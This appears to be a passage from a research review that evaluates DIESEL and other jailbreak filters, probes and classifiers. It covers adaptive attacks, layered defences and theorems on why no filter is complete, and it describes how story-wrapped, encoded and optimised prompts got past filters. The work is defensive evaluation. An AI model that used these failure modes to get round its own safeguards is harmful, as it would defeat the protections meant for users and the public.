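The reduction in compute is large. The evidence that this design protects better than the two before it is much weaker, because its rate of 0.0051 comes from a single vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. At the rate of the two-classifier design, the same number of attempts would produce 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and would produce one or none about half the time. The stronger finding is that about 1,700 hours of work produced no attack that drew sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions.

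The system with the probe refuses 0.050% of live traffic, more than the two designs before it. The 0.38% usually quoted for Anthropic's older system comes from an earlier paper. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of that design refused 0.073%, so the false alarm rates of the old and new designs are closer than the 0.38% figure suggests.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind has also put probes into public versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them. The paper's probes use hidden states from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the user's prompt, not the reply. The paper leaves probes on replies to future work, but the main difficulty it describes, finding a small harmful part in a very long text, would also affect a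 reply filter.

A basic linear probe averages the scores of all tokens. If 100 harmful tokens score 5 and 900,000 ordinary ones score −1, the average is still about −1, so the probe misses the attack. Using the highest token score instead would catch it, but a single high score anywhere in a long harmless prompt would cause a false alarm. As a compromise, the selected probe computes a weighted average over every ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest of these averages.

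The table compares these approaches with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was instructed to classify the prompts. The long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, and the probes were trained only on short ones. "Known jailbreaks" apply published techniques to harmful requests. In "story jailbreaks", another Gemini model hid the request in a narrative. The training data included neither kind.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Known jailbreaks missed | Story jailbreaks missed |
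|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average score | 99.1% | 0.5% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Probe using the highest token scores | 0% | 44.0% | 0.8% | 3.9% |
| Selected probe, ten-token averages | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

The selected probe's results on unseen attacks varied widely by attack type. It missed fewer known jailbreaks than Gemini 2.5 Flash but twice as many story jailbreaks, possibly because known techniques often leave the harmful request readable inside a template, whereas a story can spread it over many sentences. The probe also missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns, although it had been trained on conversations of that kind.

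The story prompts that Kramár and colleagues call "Adaptive Red Teaming" are a static test, because Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote each one in a single attempt with no information about the probe. The results in the column headed "Adaptive" in the DIESEL paper also come from a static test.

The selected probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short coding prompts and 6.7% of harmless questions about security. At the first rate, 100,000 prompts would produce 700 false alarms, so the researchers also tested using Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the uncertain cases. Sending 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower overall error than either classifier alone, though the margins of error were wide. The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as Flash.

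### Choosing between the designs

The designs differ most clearly in what an operator needs to run them and change them.

| Design | How to change what it blocks | Access to the model | Result on attacks outside the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIESEL's concept list | Edit a phrase | Token probabilities | 19% average ASR over four attacks, with no training |
| Atil and colleagues' reply classifier | Label new replies and retrain | None beyond the reply | 89% to 99% of unsafe replies caught, at least 20% of safe ones flagged |
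| SafeProbing | Change the disclaimer, recheck the threshold and retrain | Token probabilities and the ability to fine-tune | 2% to 5% average ASR over seven attacks |
| Kramár and colleagues' selected probe | Label new prompts and retrain | Hidden states | 2% of known jailbreaks and 42% of story jailbreaks missed |
| Cunningham and colleagues' probe and classifier | Change the written rules, generate new examples and retrain | Hidden states | One high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts |

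The designs can't be ranked by the last column, because the tests differ in their models, attacks and definitions of success. SafeProbing's tests are the closest to DIESEL's, and both include Mistral 7B and Llama Guard 3. The only attack name they share is AutoDAN, which refers to a different attack in each paper.

A fairer comparison of lists and classifiers would take little work. Researchers could embed the same replies with DIESEL's encoder, score them once with the concept list and once with a trained layer, and set both thresholds to flag the same share of harmless replies. Any difference in detection would then come from the scoring method, not the encoder.

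Anthropic writes a constitution, a set of rules about permitted and forbidden content, and uses it to generate training examples. People can revise the rules in plain language, but a change takes effect only after retraining, whereas a new phrase on DIESEL's list applies to the next reply.

A probe trained on one model won't normally work on another, because the models' hidden states differ. An operator can move a reply classifier to a new model without access to that model's internals. In Atil and colleagues' tests, a moved classifier still caught 89% of unsafe replies to plain requests, but only 55% of the replies it flagged were unsafe, compared with 87% on the model it was trained on. An operator who changes the chatbot should therefore expect to collect new examples or at least reset the threshold.

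## Attackers who know the filter, and the limits of any filter

A static test probably overestimates a filter's protection, because whoever made the prompts chose them to beat the model, not the filter. Suppose 100 jailbreak prompts all get harmful replies from a model, and a filter lets 20 of those replies through, for an attack success rate (ASR) of 20%. An attacker who can tell which 20 prompts worked will drop the rest and look for more like those 20.

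All of Ganon and colleagues' jailbreak tests of DIESEL are static, despite the column headed "Adaptive".

### How much attackers gain by adapting

Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, ran strong adaptive attacks on 12 published defences and found that none was robust. Some of the defences targeted prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI system reads.

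*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), a later paper on prompt injection, compared static and adaptive attacks by averaging the ASR of the most successful attack on each defence. On one model, the average was 21.7% with static attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. On another, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

A single defence can fail completely against an attacker who knows about it. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested seven defences on Vicuna 7B, one of the models in the DIESEL tests. A filter for improbable text blocked every prompt with a nonsense suffix, but none of 100 readable prompts that an attacker had optimised with knowledge of the filter. A probe on the model's hidden states blocked 89% of plain harmful requests, but none of the optimised prompts.

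Even an adaptive test can mislead if it uses only one kind of attack. The best of the seven defences was a guard model, an 8-billion-parameter classifier that checks both prompts and replies. It cut the ASR of the first adaptive attack from 74% to 3%. But it barely helped against a second kind of attack, which used about a thirtieth as many attempts and succeeded 19% of the time against the guard model and 22% of the time without any defence.

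Filters that use embeddings have failed too. *Jailbreaking LLMs' Safeguard with Universal Magic Words for Text Embedding Models* (2025) reports an attack that defeated safeguards built on various text encoders, and proposes a correction to the embeddings that requires no retraining. DIESEL would need its own test, with and without such a correction.

### Levels of attacker knowledge

An adaptive test has to specify what the attacker knows. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025), a study of language models as judges, describes an attacker who knows the filtering rules or detection mechanism as a stronger threat than those it tested. For an embedding-based filter, it seems useful to distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge.

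| The attacker knows | A fair test should report |
|---|---|
| That a filter exists | ASR for several kinds of attack, and the number of different prompts tried per request |
| Which replies the filter blocks | ASR after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, and what the attacker could observe after each one |
| The encoder, list and settings | The same figures, plus the computing time the attacker spent on a private copy |

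At every level, the test should also measure how useful the replies that pass the filter are to the attacker, because a reply can pass by becoming too vague to follow.

The number of attempts can change the result a great deal. DIESEL allowed 22% of the "Adaptive" attacks on Llama 3. If every new prompt for a request had an independent 22% chance, ten prompts would succeed at least once with probability

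1 − 0.78¹⁰ ≈ 0.92.

This is an upper estimate because some requests are much harder than others. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, the choice of request explained 69% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded. The true figure could still be far above 22%.

*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) shows how to report such a test. An attacking model got ten attempts at each of 30 scenarios, and the paper reports results separately by how much information the attacker had. The least informed attacker received only ordinary answers, with no signal of whether an attempt had succeeded, so the researchers gave it another model to interpret them.

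DIESEL gives a clearer signal when it stops a reply, because it always returns the same refusal sentence. When it steers a reply elsewhere, the attacker has to read the answer to notice, which isn't difficult for a person.

Anyone attacking a default installation of DIESEL can know from the start how the filter is configured, because Ganon and colleagues name the encoder and print the concept list and settings. They acknowledge that publication may inspire attacks on DIESEL, and promise to release code so that others can test it.

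### Beating the model and the filter together

Defenders can counter that fooling the filter alone achieves nothing. The same prompt must also make the model answer, and the answer must still be useful once it is disguised from the filter. These aims can conflict, because a response that avoids every concept on DIESEL's list may also leave out the details the attacker wanted.

Early evidence supported this argument. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems, so that they could jailbreak the models and check whether the answers were right. Jailbreaks reduced accuracy by up to 92%.

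Jailbreaks reduce accuracy much less in more capable models. In the Anthropic paper *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how 28 jailbreaks affected accuracy on five sets of science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while the larger Opus 4.6, with maximum thinking effort, lost 7.7%. One automated attack evaded Anthropic's deployed classifier on 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts, depending on the model, and the models lost less than 5% of their accuracy. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers not count on jailbreaks making a model less capable.

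That attack also limits what the human testing shows about Anthropic's newer system. Testers had found no complete break in about 1,700 hours, but automated searches can find different weaknesses than people do.

But the questions were multiple choice, so a correct answer could be a single letter. To evade DIESEL, an attacker needs a whole reply that the encoder doesn't recognise as harmful, and disguising long instructions may be harder than choosing an option. In a preliminary experiment on a multi-step task, the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training fell 40% under some of the jailbreaks. The argument from usefulness is probably strongest for small models and long tasks, and DIESEL's own tests used small models.

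### Adding more layers

An operator can also combine DIESEL with other defences, in the hope that one catches what another misses. How much this helps depends on whether they fail on the same inputs. If two defences allow shares p₁ and p₂ of the same attack prompts, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, the share that passes both is

p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose two defences each let through 20% of attacks, and ρ is the correlation between their failures. If the failures are unrelated, ρ is 0 and 4% of attacks pass both. With ρ = 0.5 the share is 12%, and with ρ = 1 it is 20%, so the second defence adds nothing.

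Pairing DIESEL with a classifier trained on the same encoder's embeddings would be risky, because a harmful reply that the encoder places among harmless ones would probably pass both. Llama Guard 3 uses a different model, but it also missed nearly all of Yang and colleagues' Base64 prompts, so it might fail on the same encoded replies as DIESEL.

The formula applies when both defences receive the same fixed prompts. An attacker can instead optimise a prompt against the whole system, so Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked their defences both singly and in combination. Their defences were the improbable-text filter, the guard model, two probes, a check for odd tokens, a system prompt that encourages refusal, and a method that runs the model on several altered copies of the prompt and takes a vote. None of these defences used a concept list. The table gives the results on Vicuna, with 100 harmless requests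 on topics matched to the harmful ones.

| Defence | ASR, first adaptive attack | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 8% |
| Guard model alone | 3% | 26% |
| The other six together | 57% | 82% |
| All seven together | 2% | 83% |

Adding six defences to the guard model lowered the ASR by about one point and more than tripled refusals of harmless requests. Without the guard model, the six together had an ASR of 57%, compared with 65% for the best of them alone. An operator who tested the six separately and counted only the requests that got past all of them would have expected 47%.

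Separate tests also underestimated the harm to ordinary users. When the researchers tested the seven defences separately, 60% of the harmless requests were refused by at least one of them. Together, the defences refused 83%, including 23 requests that none had refused alone. On another set of 400 harmless requests, the combination refused 398.

It is harder to tell whether the defences shared a weakness. Excluding the guard model, the average correlation between two defences' failures across requests was 0.585. But two separate runs of the attack on the undefended model had a correlation of 0.620, so much of the overlap could come from some requests being easy to get answered.

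Alotaibi and Ahmed's results also suggest that adding a perplexity filter to DIESEL would do little against someone who writes readable prompts.

### Secrecy, rate limits and account monitoring

An operator could keep the concept list private and change the encoder, so that reading the published paper no longer gives an attacker an advantage. The attacker can still see which replies get through, and can easily guess the subjects on the list, since any safety list will cover weapons, drugs and fraud.

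Rate limits slow down attackers who learn by observing how the filter behaves. Alotaibi and Ahmed's first attack evaluated a median of 720 candidate prompts per request, and their second evaluated 24. With a limit of 50 prompts a day, the first would take 15 days per request and the second less than one. But a limit does little if the attacker can download the same model, encoder and list, prepare the prompt privately, and send only the finished version.

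Account monitoring lets the operator respond to failed jailbreak attempts. With DIESEL, an operator could log each reply the cutoff stops and investigate accounts where this happens often. Steered replies would need a separate log, for example of how often reranking overrides the model's first choice. Harmless users would appear in both logs, so automatic bans would require a low false alarm rate.

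*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) explains how a developer could measure the combined effect of its safeguards. Paid testers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer plots the number answered against the time spent. Each reply gets a score from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. The testers keep their accounts, but each ban they would have received adds to their recorded time. A second team estimates how long it takes to get around identity checks and open a new account.

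The example from Clymer and colleagues concerns novices with less than $30,000, who may give up if the work takes too long. Delays are much less of an obstacle to a well-funded group. The researchers also assume that the developer buys newly discovered jailbreaks and updates the safeguards every 24 hours. DIESEL's editable list would allow quick updates, but only for weaknesses that can be fixed by adding another phrase.

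### Why no filter can recognise every disguise

Theoretical work has asked whether any filter, however good, could be complete. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, study filters that allow or forbid a text according to its meaning. Their main theorem has three premises:

- The model can apply any reversible transformation to its reply when a user describes it.
- The user may know how to reverse the transformation, and the filter can't tell which one the user has in mind.
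- If the filter forbids a text, it must also forbid every transformed version that the user could reverse.

These premises imply that the filter must allow everything or nothing. For any forbidden text x and any allowed text y, some reversible transformation turns x into y, so a user who knows how to reverse it could recover x from y. By the third premise, y is then forbidden too. Since y could be any allowed text, forbidding one text means forbidding them all.

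Under the third premise, a possible hidden message counts as an actual one. A real filter can account for how very unlikely it is that a bread recipe hides a message. The first premise is also hard to meet. Glukhov and colleagues note that models make mistakes when following such instructions, although tools that run code could help. Many ordinary codes also produce obvious gibberish, which an operator can block without decoding it.

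The theorem applies to filters that receive only the reply, as DIESEL does. Glukhov and colleagues note that it would not strictly apply to a filter that also used the prompt. They did not study filters that use hidden states.

They give two further arguments. The first is Rice's theorem, which says that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour is of a forbidden kind. The theorem assumes unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real computers, though malware detection remains difficult in practice. The second is that a user can request harmless parts in separate conversations and assemble them, though the user must already know which parts to request and how they fit together.

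Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat the problem as one of computer security, with access controls and user monitoring. Developers can still use a filter that stops most ordinary attempts, because the theorem rules out a guarantee but doesn't limit how many real attacks a filter can catch.

### Filters and cryptographic puzzles

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, consider how much computation a filter needs. Their main theorem concerns prompts and relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve. One such puzzle asks for

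r^(2^t) mod n,

the remainder when r, squared t times in a row, is divided by n. The number n is the product of two secret primes p and q. Without the primes, there is no known way to avoid doing the squarings one after another. Whoever created the puzzle can first reduce the exponent 2^t to its remainder modulo (p − 1)(q − 1).

For example, let p = 3, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10. Then n = 33 and (p − 1)(q − 1) = 20. Since 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 20, the answer is 2⁴ = 16. Someone who doesn't know the primes would need ten squarings to get the same answer. In real puzzles the primes are very large and t can be in the billions.

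Ball and colleagues prove that, if such puzzles exist, someone could build a model that finds and obeys harmful instructions locked inside innocent-looking prompts. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't distinguish these prompts from ordinary ones. They assume that the model is specially constructed, that the attacker knows how to write prompts for it, and that the filter can't access the model's internals. Two variants of the result drop the condition that the filter is much faster than the model, but they require the model and the attacker to cooperate, for example by sharing a secret key.

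A second theorem covers filters on replies. For every model, there is a modified model and a definition of harm such that the modified model's replies are harmful, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the original model's. This holds even if the filter uses more computation than the model. Under this definition, whether a reply is harmful depends on the solution to a puzzle that the filter can't solve in any practical time.

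That premise excludes the cases DIESEL is meant for. Ball and colleagues write that output filters are "trivial to construct" when it is easy to determine whether a reply is harmful, and a competent reader can easily recognise bomb instructions in plain English. The theorem is more relevant to replies such as a complex business plan whose harmful consequences appear only later.

Ball and colleagues defend their artificial constructions by noting that weaknesses once considered contrived have led to real attacks, including the theft of over $60 million in cryptocurrency in 2016. That history is a good reason not to promise that a filter is secure against every model and attacker, but it doesn't show how often someone with an ordinary chatbot and a public jailbreak would succeed.

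### A test that would settle DIESEL's robustness

Experiments are needed to show how well DIESEL resists informed attackers. A test could start with the 200 standard HarmBench requests, run on the three chat models that Ganon and colleagues used and on a larger, recent one. With 200 requests and an attack success rate of 20%, the 95% margin of error for each model would be about 5.5 percentage points. Running the same attacks against several versions of DIESEL would show which part of it provides the protection.

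| Version | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| No defence, always the most probable token | The effect of removing randomness |
| One candidate token, default cutoff | The effect of the cutoff |
| Five candidates, cutoff set to 0 | The effect of reranking |
| Full DIESEL, published settings | The combined effect |
| Full DIESEL, private list | How much secrecy helps |
| Trained classifier on the same encoder | Whether a concept list is the best way to use the embeddings |

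Researchers should test each version against attackers at all three levels of knowledge, with the same number of attempts and more than one kind of attack. The attackers should optimise against each version separately. Researchers should then run the resulting prompts on the undefended model, because attacking a filter sometimes produces prompts that are better at jailbreaking the model itself.

Tests of a filter should include human attackers as well as automated attacks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends keeping the testers separate from the defence's developers, to avoid shared blind spots, and giving the testers extra advantages because real attackers may put in much more effort. The results should include how many hours the testers spent. *Constitutional Classifiers* estimated 4,720 hours of jailbreak attempts on Anthropic's earlier system, with a 90%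 confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

The judge should decode or translate replies where necessary and score them against the undefended model's answers, as Clymer and colleagues propose. It should not be Llama Guard 3, because that model's categories overlap with DIESEL's list. People should check a sample of the replies and every reply the judge refuses to label. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, the judge refused to label 240 of 8,003 replies. Most of these were successful attacks, and counting them all as safe would have lowered the ASR by 7 to 9 points for most defences.

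Every version also needs a test on harmless questions about the same subjects, with the cutoffs for the list and the classifier set to give equal false alarm rates.

The researchers should decide in advance what would count as success. Suppose the undefended ASR is 90% and fully informed attackers have 100 attempts per request. If they get useful answers to fewer than 30% of requests, DIESEL's static results are a fair guide to its strength, at least for that amount of effort. If they reach 80%, DIESEL mainly protects against people who reuse public jailbreaks. If attackers reach 80% only when they know the list, an operator should write a private one and limit how often users can probe it.
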